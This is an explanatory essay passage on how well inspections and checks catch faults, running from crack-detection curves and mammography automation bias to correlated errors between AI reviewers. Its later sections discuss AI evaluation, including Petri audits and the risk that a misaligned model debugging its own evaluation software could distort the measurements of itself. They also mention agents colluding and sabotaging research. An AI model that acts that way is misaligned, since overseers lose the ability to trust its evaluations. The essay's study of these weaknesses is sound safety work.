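Here *a* is the size of the flaw, *a*₅₀ is the size the inspection finds half the time, and β determines how steeply the curve rises. If *a*₅₀ is 2 mm and β is 3, the inspection finds 11% of 1 mm cracks, 50% of 2 mm cracks and about 90% of 4.2 mm cracks.

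The 4.2 mm figure is an estimate from a limited number of specimens. Engineers therefore calculate a lower confidence limit for the whole curve and find the flaw size at which that limit reaches 90%. They can be 95% confident that the inspection finds at least 90% of flaws of this size, which is written *a*₉₀/₉₅. In this example it might be 5 mm. The US Department of Defense's handbook *Nondestructive Evaluation System Reliability Assessment* (2009) recommends at least 60 flaws for an experiment that records only hits and misses.

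For a single flaw size, engineers can use the same formula as for an audit sample. If an inspection finds all 29 flaws in a test set of 29, engineers can be 95% confident that its detection rate is at least 90%. If it misses one, it would need to find 45 out of 46 to support the same conclusion.

Aviation engineers use this figure to help decide how often an aircraft must be inspected. They assume that an inspection has missed a crack too small to be found reliably, calculate how long the crack would take to grow to a dangerous size, and schedule another inspection well before then. If they use an *a*₉₀/₉₅ of 5 mm but the true value is 8 mm, a missed crack may be larger than they assumed, and the interval may be too long.

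The curve describes flaws like those in the specimens. Many specimens have machined notches, which can reflect sound more strongly than a tight natural crack. The specimens lie on a bench, whereas a real weld may be hard to reach, rough or hot. Inspectors also know they are being tested and that there are flaws to find. The curve accounts only for flaw size, so even if it looks good, a large crack at an unfavourable angle can be almost invisible.

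Trained models need many examples, but real cracks in reactor parts are rare. In *Augmented Ultrasonic Data for Machine Learning* (2021), Virkkunen, Koskinen and colleagues electronically copied the signals of a few real cracks into other places in their ultrasonic scans, with variations. A neural network trained on the results performed about as well as human inspectors. However, thousands of copies of a few cracks still cover only a few kinds of crack. If the test images come from the same originals, they can't show how the network would handle a crack that formed in a different way.

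### How nuclear inspectors qualify a model

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission relies on performance demonstration for many ultrasonic inspections, in which inspectors must find flaws in realistic mock-ups without being told where the flaws are, using the same procedure and equipment as at the plant. The commission has paid for research on trained models. In *An Assessment of Machine Learning Applied to Ultrasonic Nondestructive Evaluation* (2023), Sun, Ramuhalli and Meyer of Oak Ridge National Laboratory found that models could classify ultrasonic data accurately, but the results depended on how well the training data represented the inspection. The report is technical advice to the regulator and does not permit plants to replace inspectors with models.

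ENIQ, a European network that develops methods for qualifying nuclear inspections, asks for a technical justification as well as practical trials. The justification is a document that gives the physical reasons and other evidence for expecting the inspection to find the relevant flaws. ENIQ's 2021 recommended practice for systems that use machine learning keeps this approach, with particular emphasis on the training data and on testing with separate data.

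The written justification is valuable because no set of specimens can include every flaw. For a conventional ultrasonic inspection, an engineer can calculate whether sound will reflect from a crack at a given angle. It is much harder to explain why a neural network will recognise that echo, so qualifying the network has to depend more on trials.

### Inspectors who trust the software

A model can also change how carefully people inspect. The clearest evidence comes from mammography, where radiologists have long used software that marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays. *Effects of Incorrect Computer-aided Detection (CAD) Output on Human Decision-making in Mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) compared two groups of about 20 readers who examined the same images, one with the software's marks and one without. When the software left an image with cancer unmarked, readers who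 had the software found 21% of the cancers, compared with 46% for those who worked alone. The readers with the software seem to have treated the absence of a mark as evidence that the image showed no cancer.

Experience reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists assessed mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from about 82% to 46% among the most experienced. Software errors were more common in both studies than they would be in practice, so the studies are better evidence that the effect exists than of its size.

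Comparable experiments with industrial inspectors are scarcer. Bertovic's thesis *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing* (2016) treats over-reliance on automated aids as a risk of mechanised inspection. The rarity of flaws in factories and power plants is another reason to expect it there. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for objects in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The 2017 railway study suggested a similar explanation for its inspectors' tendency to report no defect.

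This weakens the common safeguard of having software inspect everything while a person remains responsible for the result. If the person's detection rate falls from 46% to 21% on the images that the software gets wrong, a rate measured without the software does not show how well the two will perform together. An inspection company would have to test them together, using flaws that the software is known to miss.

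### A trial that counted the missed cases

The MASAI trial in Sweden tested an AI system on real patients, using it to choose which screening mammograms received a full check. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram there. In the trial, the system gave each one a risk score from 1 to 10, and only those with a score of 10 got a second reader. The radiologists could also see the score and the system's marks. Using the system reduced the number of readings by 44%.

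Between 2021 and 2022, the researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this method or to the usual two readers, then followed them for two years. They counted *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. The count includes both tumours that the screening missed and tumours that grew afterwards. Random assignment should make the tumours that grew afterwards about equally common in both groups, so a substantial difference would suggest that one method missed more cancers than the other.

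Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. There were 82 interval cancers among 53,043 women in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000) and 93 among 52,872 in the other group (1.76 per 1,000). The rate was 12% lower in the AI group, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it did, but it didn't prove that AI reduces interval cancers. Screening found 338 cancers in the AI group, or 80.5% of all those that came to light, and 262 in the other group, or 73.8%. The share of healthy women correctly cleared was 98.5% in both groups.

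Engineers seldom have an equivalent, mainly because the failures that matter are so rare. The trial recorded 175 interval cancers. If missed flaws caused one part in 100,000 to fail, researchers would need to follow about 17.5 million parts to see 175 failures. Missed cancers also tend to be discovered because patients fall ill and see a doctor, whereas a cracked part that holds until its owner scraps it leaves no record unless somebody cuts it open. No regulator would let a reactor vessel run until it failed to find out what an inspector had missed.

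A trial could measure missed defects instead of accidents. Under the railway waiver, the regulator could have randomly assigned similar stretches of track to one or two visual inspections a week, with the instrument running on all of them. After a year, a separate team could have examined a random sample on foot. Any increase in loose bolts or rotten ties on the less inspected track would show up long before it caused a measurable rise in derailments. Instead, the railroads choose which routes to include, and the regulator compares each route mainly with its own past record.

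## Does a second check catch what the first one misses?

If a railway uses both a laser and a human inspector, a defect gets through only when both miss it. Suppose each misses 10% of defects. Together they would miss 1% if their misses were independent, but the defects that one check misses are often hard for the other to find too, so the combined miss rate is often higher.

### The mathematics of shared misses

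Suppose the braking company uses two selectors and runs every test that either one picks. Each selector misses 10% of faults overall. It misses 2% of the easy faults, which make up 90% of the total, and 82% of the hard ones.

If the two selectors' misses are independent for any particular fault, both miss an easy fault 0.04% of the time (0.02²) and a hard fault 67% of the time (0.82²). Averaged over all faults, both miss 6.8%, nearly seven times the 1% that came from multiplying their overall miss rates.

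In general, let *a* be the probability that the first check misses a given fault and *b* the probability that the second does. The chance that both miss a randomly chosen fault is

E[*a*]E[*b*] + Cov(*a*, *b*)

E stands for the average over all faults. The covariance, Cov, is positive if the faults that are hard for one check tend to be hard for the other. It is the average, over all faults, of (*a* minus its average) times (*b* minus its average). In the example, the formula gives 0.01 + 0.0576, or 6.8%.

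Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) derived this result for fault-finding methods in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*. If a company applies the same method twice, *a* and *b* are equal and the covariance is the variance of *a*, which can't be negative. Repeating a method therefore never beats the independence prediction, and does worse whenever some faults are harder to find than others. Two different methods can beat the prediction if the faults that are hard for one are easy for the other, because the covariance is then negative.

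The idea began with research on writing programs rather than testing them. In 1985, Eckhardt and Lee showed that two teams who never communicate should still expect their programs to fail on the same inputs if some inputs are harder to handle than others. In 1989, Littlewood and Miller extended the model to teams that deliberately use different methods, which introduced the covariance. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an invented example in which one program fails on 0.58% of inputs and two fail together on 0.37%, compared with the 0.003% expected if their failures were independent.

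These averages count every fault equally. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues also give a version that weights each fault by how often it makes the program fail, and a safety team could weight faults by harm in the same way.

### Redundant checks and successive stages

The company's two selectors are *redundant* checks, because only one of them has to pick a test that can expose the fault. Testing also has *successive stages* that must all succeed. A selector has to choose a test that can expose the fault, the test has to reveal it when it runs, and a person or grader has to judge the result correctly. If these stages succeed independently 95%, 90% and 90% of the time, the company finds 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90, or about 77%, of its faults.

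Two checks can be redundant, meaning each backs up the other, even if one happens after the other. For example, two reviewers who read the same code in turn are redundant if either can stop the release.

Shared weaknesses make redundant checks less effective, but they make successive stages lose fewer faults than they would if the stages failed independently. Suppose two successive stages each fail on 2% of easy faults, which make up 90% of the total, and 82% of hard ones, for an overall failure rate of 10%. If the stages failed independently, both would succeed on 81% of faults. With these shared weaknesses, both succeed on 0.9 × 0.98² + 0.1 × 0.18², or about 87%, because many of the faults the second stage would lose were already lost at the first.

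| | Faults missed by two redundant checks | Faults missed by two successive stages |
|---|---|---|
| Independent misses | 1% | 19% |
| Same faults hard for both | 6.8% | 13.2% |

The overall success rate for the chain of three stages could be as low as 75% if each stage loses different faults, or as high as 90% if they lose the same ones. Errors compound along such a chain because each imperfect stage can lose more faults, but shared blind spots don't make this compounding worse. They are harmful when a company relies on one check to make up for another, for instance when a second model reviews the tests that the first one skipped.

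The better average also doesn't help the company find the hard faults. In the two-stage example, it finds only 3% of them, and making one stage perfect would raise that to just 18%. If one of the hard faults stops the brakes from responding when radar and camera disagree, the company would probably miss it despite the 87% overall rate.

### Twenty-seven programs for the same task

The best-known test of independence involved *N-version programming*, in which separate teams write versions of the same program, all the versions run at once, and the system uses the majority's answer. The very high reliability expected of this method depended on the versions failing independently.

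*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes an experiment in which 27 students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work, accepted a program only if it passed 200 random tests, and then ran all 27 on a million more.

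Twenty-three of the programs were right more than 99.9% of the time, but two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times. The published statistics imply that there would have been about 126 such cases if the programs had failed independently. About half the faults involved more than one program. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. Neither studying at different universities nor having more experience prevented shared faults. The most experienced real-time programmer's program shared several faults with other students' programs.

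Algirdas Avizienis, who helped invent N-version programming, and three of his former students criticized the experiment, arguing that the students who wrote the programs had followed no rigorous development process, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that the task was too small to allow much diversity. In their own later experiment with six versions, they had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

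Knight and Leveson pointed out in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, so counting identical faults can't show whether programs fail independently. They added that a NASA-led study of 20 programs had also rejected independence, and that one of the critics had worked on it. The critics had no measurements to show that a stricter process would reduce shared failures, though they may have been right.

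Voting still greatly reduced failures. According to the reply, single programs failed about 700 times in a million runs on average, and groups of three failed about 40 times. Given the programs' individual failure rates, groups of three would have failed about once if their failures had been independent. The experiment therefore supports using several versions, but not calculating their combined failure rate by multiplying the individual rates.

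Forty years later, in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to AI coding agents, using 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 tests. In a million further tests, at least two programs failed together on 429 inputs. If the programs had failed independently, the expected number would have been 115.

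Having the AI programs vote in groups of three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, about a threefold improvement, compared with about eighteenfold for the students' programs. One reason seems to be that more of the AI programs failed together on the same input. On the inputs where at least two programs failed, a random group of three would have lost the vote about 31% of the time, compared with about 3% for the students' programs. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, which every agent had received. Even so, 68% of the possible groups of three never failed in the million tests.

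### Reading code and running it

Versions of a program all have to do the same job, but checks can work in completely different ways. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues had data from an experiment on railway signalling software in which 27 students looked for faults by reading the code and 36 others by running tests. The experiment used two programs, each with eight planted faults.

In the second program, 94% of the testers missed one fault that only 15% of the code readers missed. The readers did worse on another fault, which 81% of them missed, compared with 28% of the testers. The table shows what the miss rates for individual faults imply about pairs of checks.

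| Planted faults missed by both checks | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two people reading the code | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two people testing | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One reading, one testing | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| One reading, one testing, if independent | 19.4% | 21.7% |

On both programs, combining the two methods worked better than repeating either one. On the second program, the combination also did better than independence would predict, because the covariance was negative. With only eight faults per program, the figures are imprecise, and a different set of faults might have changed the sign of the covariance.

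The type of fault was part of the explanation. Readers missed 70% of faults in the code that describes train routes, while testers missed 29%. For all other faults, readers missed 33% and testers 55%. Littlewood and colleagues could use those four rates and the share of each type to predict that one reader and one tester would both miss 18.8% of faults across the two programs, close to the 18.9% calculated from all 16 faults.

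This is useful because a company rarely sees exactly the same fault twice, but it can collect miss rates for types of fault and apply them to a new program. The prediction may be less accurate elsewhere because it depends on finding types within which the two methods' misses are almost independent. Littlewood and colleagues were surprised that the types they used came so close to independence.

### How often AI models make the same mistakes

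A company can easily ask a second AI model to check the first one's work, but the two may make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied over 350 models, mainly through their answers to multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

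Models from the same company agreed on more wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. This is a problem for a safety team, which would naturally choose the most accurate models available as its two checkers.

These percentages measure how often two wrong models give the same wrong answer, whereas the overlap in the covariance formula is how often both are wrong. Some of the agreement comes from the questions, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the rest. But identical mistakes are still dangerous if people treat agreement as confirmation, or if a grader marks a wrong answer correct because it would have made the same mistake.

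Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured whether models are wrong on the same items. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one contradicts the other. A standard formula converts the number of judges, *k*, and the average correlation between their errors, φ, into an equivalent number of independent votes:

*k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

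On the main set of 1,000 items, the correlation between the judges' errors (φ) was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges of the same kind could not raise this above 1 ÷ 0.39, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The best single judge roughly matched or beat the whole panel on all three sets Kohli tried. By the same measure, human annotators were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes.

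The correct answer in this study was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and people disagreed widely on many items, so some of the models' shared errors may be defensible readings. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for ten other judges, which together provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent votes.

Voting can also discard correct answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Test selection can avoid this problem because it doesn't need a vote. If either of two selectors picks a test, the braking company can run it in two minutes.

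In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites as typical of human forecasters. This figure deserves less weight than it seems to because those models are now old. Spiro also estimates that they had probably seen the answers to 27% of the questions in training, though excluding these questions barely changed the result.

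The larger problem is that Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Because the same outcome goes into every model's error, the errors are correlated even if the forecasts are unrelated. If half the answers are yes, two programs that output random numbers between 0 and 1 will have an error correlation of 0.75. The models may well share mistakes, but the 0.77 correlation is weak evidence that they do.

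Models share some weaknesses but not others. *Blind-Spots-Bench* (Santelmo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 235 questions that are easy for people. No model got more than 60% right when counting objects in images, but on other tasks the models had different strengths, and none was best at everything. A second model could therefore help with some tasks and do little for others.

### Review by a second model

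Asking a model to check its own work is a poor second check. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) cites a test of 14 models in which an average of 64.5% of a model's own errors survived its self-check, although the models caught the same errors when they came from elsewhere. If every reviewer shares a blind spot that contains 5% of errors, repeating the review will never reduce the misses below 5%.

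*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared review by the same model with review by a different one. Claude Opus 4.6 had written 30 samples, a mix of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. One review by Claude in a new session found 56 of the 150 errors, and one by GPT-5.4, from a different company, found 64. The two reviews had 35 errors in common, so together they found 85 (57%). Two reviews by Claude together found only 64 (43%).

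Claude and GPT-5.4 missed the same 65 errors, or 43% of the total. That share would have been 36% if their misses were independent, so their misses were positively correlated, but the second model was still well worth having. Both were much worse at finding omissions than factual errors. On average, Claude found 48% of the factual errors per review but only 19% of the places where a necessary function was missing, while GPT-5.4 found 58% and 21%. Omissions may be hard to notice for any reviewer who sees only what was included.

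The benefit may come from GPT-5.4 being a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. On the 29 pieces where the comparison was possible, one review by each model found 82 errors and two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A weaker outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. The outside reviewers did better on tutorials, but Claude scored highest on code.

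The 57% may also be too optimistic. Claude's three rounds of review found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the main comparison used the round that found 56. Other pairings of a Claude review with a GPT-5.4 review found as few as 45%. A program matched comments to planted errors, and Song did not check the results by hand. About 70% of both reviewers' comments matched no planted error. Some of those may have described real defects that nobody planted, but someone would have to read them all to find out.

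### Making checks differ

Buying the second model from another company does not guarantee that it is independent of the first. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) notes that companies train on overlapping public data and sometimes build on the same base models, so a different vendor is weak evidence of independence. It recommends measuring the overlap initially and after every model update. It adds that no combination of models can find faults in a specification that they all take for granted. If the braking specification never mentions low sun, for example, two selectors and three graders that rely on it will all have that gap.

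A second check can catch more of what the first one misses if it is trained on different data. At BMW, a test selector trained on past failures and another trained on developers' edits did better together than either did alone. But both have little data on tests that have never failed and that nobody edits, so they are likely to miss the same failures there.

A random draw from the skipped tests is more independent of the selector, because it doesn't use a model's scores at all. For faults that each break one test, *b* is the same for every fault, so the covariance is exactly zero. Random tests miss most faults on any one night, but they are no more likely to miss the faults the selector tends to miss than other faults. A fixed list of tests chosen for severity can do better still by making the covariance negative, if it includes tests for dangerous faults that the selector tends to rank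 low.

People bring knowledge that isn't in the training data, but they also share misconceptions, as the 27 students did. Seeing the software's verdict first also makes them less independent, as it did the mammogram readers. A company that wants a separate human check should therefore have the inspector record findings before seeing the software's.

Estimating how many faults any two checks both miss, using only the faults they found, requires an assumption about independence. In Song's data, assuming the reviews were independent gives a large underestimate. Claude found 35 of the 64 errors that GPT-5.4 found, or 55%. If the reviews were independent, Claude's 56 finds would also be about 55% of all the errors, which implies a total of 102, with 17 missed by both. There were actually 150 errors, and both reviewers missed 65.

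Song could count those 65 only because the errors were planted. The braking company can plant faults too. By the rule of three, it would need to plant about 300, with none missed by both checks, to be 95% confident that the two checks together miss fewer than 1%. If most of the 300 are misspelt dashboard messages, the company will learn very little about the brakes, so it needs a separate count for each type of fault that could hurt someone.

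## What goes wrong when AI models write or choose tests for other AI models?

The braking company's selector can only pick from tests people have already written. AI developers also use models to write the tests, because nobody can list in advance everything a user might ask a chatbot or an AI agent might do with a company's email. They have done this since at least 2022, when Ethan Perez and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic had language models write 154 sets of questions for testing language models. Models now also act out scenarios with the system under test and help repair the software that runs the tests. Statistical models pick a few questions to represent a set of thousands.

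### One automated audit, step by step

In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a free tool in which one AI model tests another. Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute uses it to test whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, to keep it independent of any AI company.

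An audit starts when a human researcher writes a short description of a situation, called a *seed*. In one of Anthropic's examples, the model under test works for a fictional company and gets a routine task, such as summarising documents, but the files contain evidence of wrongdoing. The researcher wants to know whether the model will disclose the wrongdoing without permission.

A second model, the auditor, builds a scenario from the seed. It writes the opening instructions, invents the company and its documents, and plays the user. If the model under test tries to open a file or send an email, the auditor makes up the result, because the files and email system don't exist. The auditor can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. A grader then scores the transcript from 0 to 1 on qualities such as deception and sycophancy, and researchers read the transcripts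 with the most worrying scores.

Having an AI model write tests takes minutes of a researcher's time, so researchers can try many variations. Anthropic's staff found that some models tried to report plainly harmless conduct as wrongdoing, such as a company putting sugar in candy. They might not have thought to build a test for this by hand.

Like software testing, an audit reveals a failure only if every stage works. If no seed leads towards a dangerous behaviour, the audit will almost certainly miss it, however good the auditor and grader are.

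### Failures that no scenario covers

Petri's first release had 111 seeds, which Anthropic said were too few to explore many edge cases. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 more, including some about AI agents colluding with one another. A strong tendency to collude would probably not have changed a model's scores on the original seeds.

Anthropic's researchers get ideas for seeds from real incidents, other research and conversations with colleagues. They include behaviour that may only matter in future models. After trying the draft seeds on a few existing models, they drop the seeds that are unlikely to be informative. This saves effort, but a scenario that no current model fails can look uninformative even if a later model would fail it.

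*AlphaPetri*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, argues that hand-written seeds reflect their writers' assumptions and suggests generating them automatically. The seeds would then reflect the assumptions of the model that generates them. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) describe a tool that has a model write scenarios from a researcher's description of one behaviour. When they asked several models to write political questions, GPT-5 wrote mostly neutral ones, while Grok 4 wrote more Democratic-leaning ones than any of the others.

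Test results can also depend on which model conducts the conversation, called the auditor. Gupta and colleagues gave some models hidden instructions to behave oddly, for example by becoming more and more peppy. With most auditors, the peppy model's score differed from a normal model's by about six points on a ten-point scale, but with GPT-5 as the auditor, the difference was only one point. A team that used only GPT-5 might have concluded that the trait barely existed.

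Automatic generation can also make coverage look broader than it is. At one of Bloom's settings, 50 tests consist of ten scenarios and four variations on each. Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI*, used models to generate more than 1,000 scenarios from 50 to 75 hand-written templates, two or three for each of 25 pairings of a risk with a type of scenario. A second model added variety by rejecting drafts that were too similar to earlier ones, but every scenario still belongs to one of seven risk categories that people chose, and the researchers acknowledge that their list is not exhaustive.

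The best evidence for Bloom comes from tests on models deliberately altered to behave oddly. Bloom distinguished the altered model from the normal one for nine of ten behaviours. The exception was self-promotion, which the normal model did just as often, so Bloom arguably missed nothing. However, with nine successes out of nine, we can only be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 28%. The researchers also told Bloom which behaviour to look for, so the experiment doesn't measure how often it would miss something nobody had thought of.

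The mix of seeds also affects the overall score. Suppose 18 of Petri's 181 seeds give a model a chance to deceive someone, and it does so in half of them. If each deception scores 1 and everything else scores 0, the model's average is about 5%. Replacing 18 unrelated seeds with more chances to deceive would raise the average to about 10%, even though the model hadn't changed. Anthropic therefore advises using the scores to compare models, not as absolute rates.

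### Choosing a few questions to stand for thousands

The closest match to test selection is running only part of a *benchmark*, a fixed set of questions used to compare models. *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) reported that 100 carefully chosen questions were enough to estimate a model's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark of 14,000 questions.

These methods learn from older models that have answered every question, much as Facebook's selector learned from past test results. A new model answers only a few questions, and the method predicts its score on the full set. Researchers measure the average error as

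(1 ÷ *T*) × Σ |true score − predicted score|

where *T* is the number of new models and Σ adds up over all of them.

In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with at least 84 models for each. In one experiment, they split the models into old and new at random. In the other, the weakest 50% were old and the strongest 30% were new, which is closer to what a developer faces when testing its latest model. In both experiments, the new models answered only 50 questions. The table shows the average errors in percentage points.

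| Method | New models similar to old ones | New models stronger than old ones |
|---|---|---|
| Average score on random questions | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Random questions plus regression | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Best of 10,000 random sets plus regression | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| GP-IRT, a method from *tinyBenchmarks* | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Random questions plus a correction (AIPW) | 3.3 | 4.0 |

When the models were similar, regression reduced the error considerably, and trying 10,000 sets of questions helped only slightly more. The choice of questions therefore mattered less than how the method turned the answers into a prediction. On stronger models, the same regression had about three times the error of averaging the answers to random questions.

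A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose the old models score around 45% on the full benchmark. On 50 questions, an unusually high score is partly luck, so the regression learns to pull it back towards 45%:

predicted score = 45 + 0.6 × (sample score − 45)

A new model that gets 90% on the sample is predicted to score 72%. If its true score is also 90%, the prediction is 18 points too low. This would be dangerous if the benchmark measured hacking skill and the company added safeguards only for models that scored above 80%.

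Asking more questions reduces sampling error but doesn't fix a prediction rule that no longer applies. When the number of questions rose from 50 to 200, the random average's error on stronger models fell from 4.6 points to 2.0, while the regression method's error fell only from 13.6 to 11.1.

Zhang and colleagues also claim that a random average beats every other method if it gets twice as many questions, even when the models are similar. This is inconsistent with their own averages, in which the random average had an error of 3.3 points with 100 questions and regression had 2.9 with 50. Their conclusion about stronger models has much better support.

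Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, found the same pattern while developing a method that picks questions whose answers help predict a model's total score and overlap little in the information they provide. On models similar to those used to pick the questions, their best version had a typical error of 1.9 points, compared with 3.5 for a simple average over randomly chosen questions. On stronger models, its error rose to 11.4 points, compared with 3.8 for the random average. They advise against using the chosen questions on models much better or worse than the original ones, because such a model might pass or fail all of them.

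The correction in the table's last row, *augmented inverse propensity weighting* (AIPW), is related to the weighting described earlier for skipped tests. It starts with the score on *n* random questions out of *N* and adjusts for whether they were unusually easy or hard:

estimate = sample score + (1 − *n* ÷ *N*) × (predicted score on the other questions − predicted score on the sample)

Suppose a model gets 60% on 50 questions out of 1,000. A regression based on older models predicts 58% on those 50 and 54% on the other 950, so the sample was probably easier than average. AIPW therefore adjusts the estimate to 60 + 0.95 × (54 − 58), or 56.2%. If the regression is useless and predicts the same score for both groups, the estimate is the sample score. This is why AIPW still works on stronger models, though there it improves on the average from a random sample by only 0.6 points.

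### Tests that adapt to the model

Some newer methods choose each question on the basis of the answers so far, as some school and university entrance exams do. They use *item response theory*, which gives each model an ability θ, and each question a difficulty *b* and a number *a* for how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. The probability of a correct answer is

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

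After each answer, the method updates its estimate of θ and picks the question with the most information at that ability, which is

*a*² × P × (1 − P)

Adaptive tests choose questions by how much the answer would reveal about a model's ability. An answer reveals most when the model has an even chance of getting the question right, so strong models get harder questions. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) reports that on MMLU, adaptive testing measured ability better than random sampling and gave steadier results from one stage of training to the next, with a fiftieth of the questions. It estimated the questions' properties from the answers of 102 models. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) used more than 3,000 models, which should make it more likely that a new model resembles at least one of them.

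These results don't contradict those of Zhang and colleagues. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* follows models during training, when each version resembles the last, and it estimates ability instead of predicting the percentage correct. Methods based on item response theory also handled stronger models better than regression did. In the tests by Bowyer and colleagues, the error of one such method rose only from 2.4 to 4.3 points, though the higher error was still slightly worse than that of a random average.

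For safety, the larger problem is that the formula gives little weight to questions a model rarely fails, however severe the failure. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies adaptive testing to safety benchmarks, where P is the chance of a safe answer. If two questions have the same *a*, and a model answers one safely half the time and the other 99% of the time, their information is proportional to 0.25 and 0.0099. The method therefore scores the first question about 25 times higher, even if failing it means a rude remark and failing the second means giving instructions for a weapon. This is reasonable for measuring a model's general level of safety, but it puts questions that test for rare, severe failures near the bottom of the list, like the brake test. A developer would need to ask such questions every time, regardless of their score.

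*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicts a model's score on a benchmark from its scores on others. It estimates how reliable each prediction is, partly from how much different predictors disagree. Disagreement is a useful warning, but when the predictors agree, that is weaker evidence that a prediction is reliable, because they learn from the same older models and can all be wrong about a new one.

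### Models that repair the evaluation software

AI systems also write much of the software that runs these tests and records the results. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's report on the model's testing, has a section on the integrity of evaluations under time pressure. Anthropic admits there that it used the model to debug the software for evaluating it, as Peter Wildeford points out in a comment quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic also acknowledges that a misaligned model could influence "the very infrastructure designed to measure its capabilities".

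*When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that Anthropic admitted this circularity without resolving it. Mowshowitz adds that most of the system card consists of Claude evaluating Claude with little or no human supervision. In April 2026, Anthropic also had one of its models, Claude Mythos Preview, review the alignment report for Claude Opus 4.7. According to the published review, the evaluation took place under time pressure.

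A model can distort test results without being hostile. Suppose the evaluation software crashes on one hacking task in ten, and the evaluating model records each crash as "task not completed". The report will understate the tested model's hacking ability. This is the same mistake as recording skipped tests as "not failed".

Engineers can guard against such mistakes by keeping a set of transcripts with known results and running the software on them before and after each repair. If any result changes, a person should find out why. Kumarage and colleagues take a different precaution when they generate tests, giving each model only part of the plan so that no single model can control the whole evaluation.

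### Can a model find its own blind spots?

A developer might ask a selector or auditor what it is likely to miss. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) offers a proof that this approach has a strict limit.

Write P(*s*) for everything a system perceives of an input *s*. Two inputs, *s* and *t*, are indistinguishable to the system if P(*s*) = P(*t*). Mahran assumes that everything the system does depends on the input only through this perception. Any output, including a report about its own weaknesses, must then have the form *g*(P(*s*)) for some function *g*. If the system cannot distinguish *s* from *t*,

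*g*(P(*s*)) = *g*(P(*t*))

The output is therefore the same for both, and it can't indicate that they differ.

The proof is correct, and it applies directly to a selector like Facebook's, which receives features of a code change instead of the code itself. Suppose two changes to the same file on the same day have identical features. One corrects a comment, while the other reverses a comparison and stops the brakes from responding. The selector has to give the brake test the same score for both changes, and no query based on those features could distinguish them.

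Running the brake test on both changes would reveal it immediately, and the proof doesn't rule this out. Mahran gives an example of 20 worked solutions to a problem, each pairing one of ten possible answers with either valid or flawed reasoning. A grader that reads only the answers can sort the solutions into ten groups. With a second grader that reads only the reasoning, the two together can distinguish all 20. The proof also covers only inputs presented separately. Presenting both at once creates a new input, and the system may then detect the difference.

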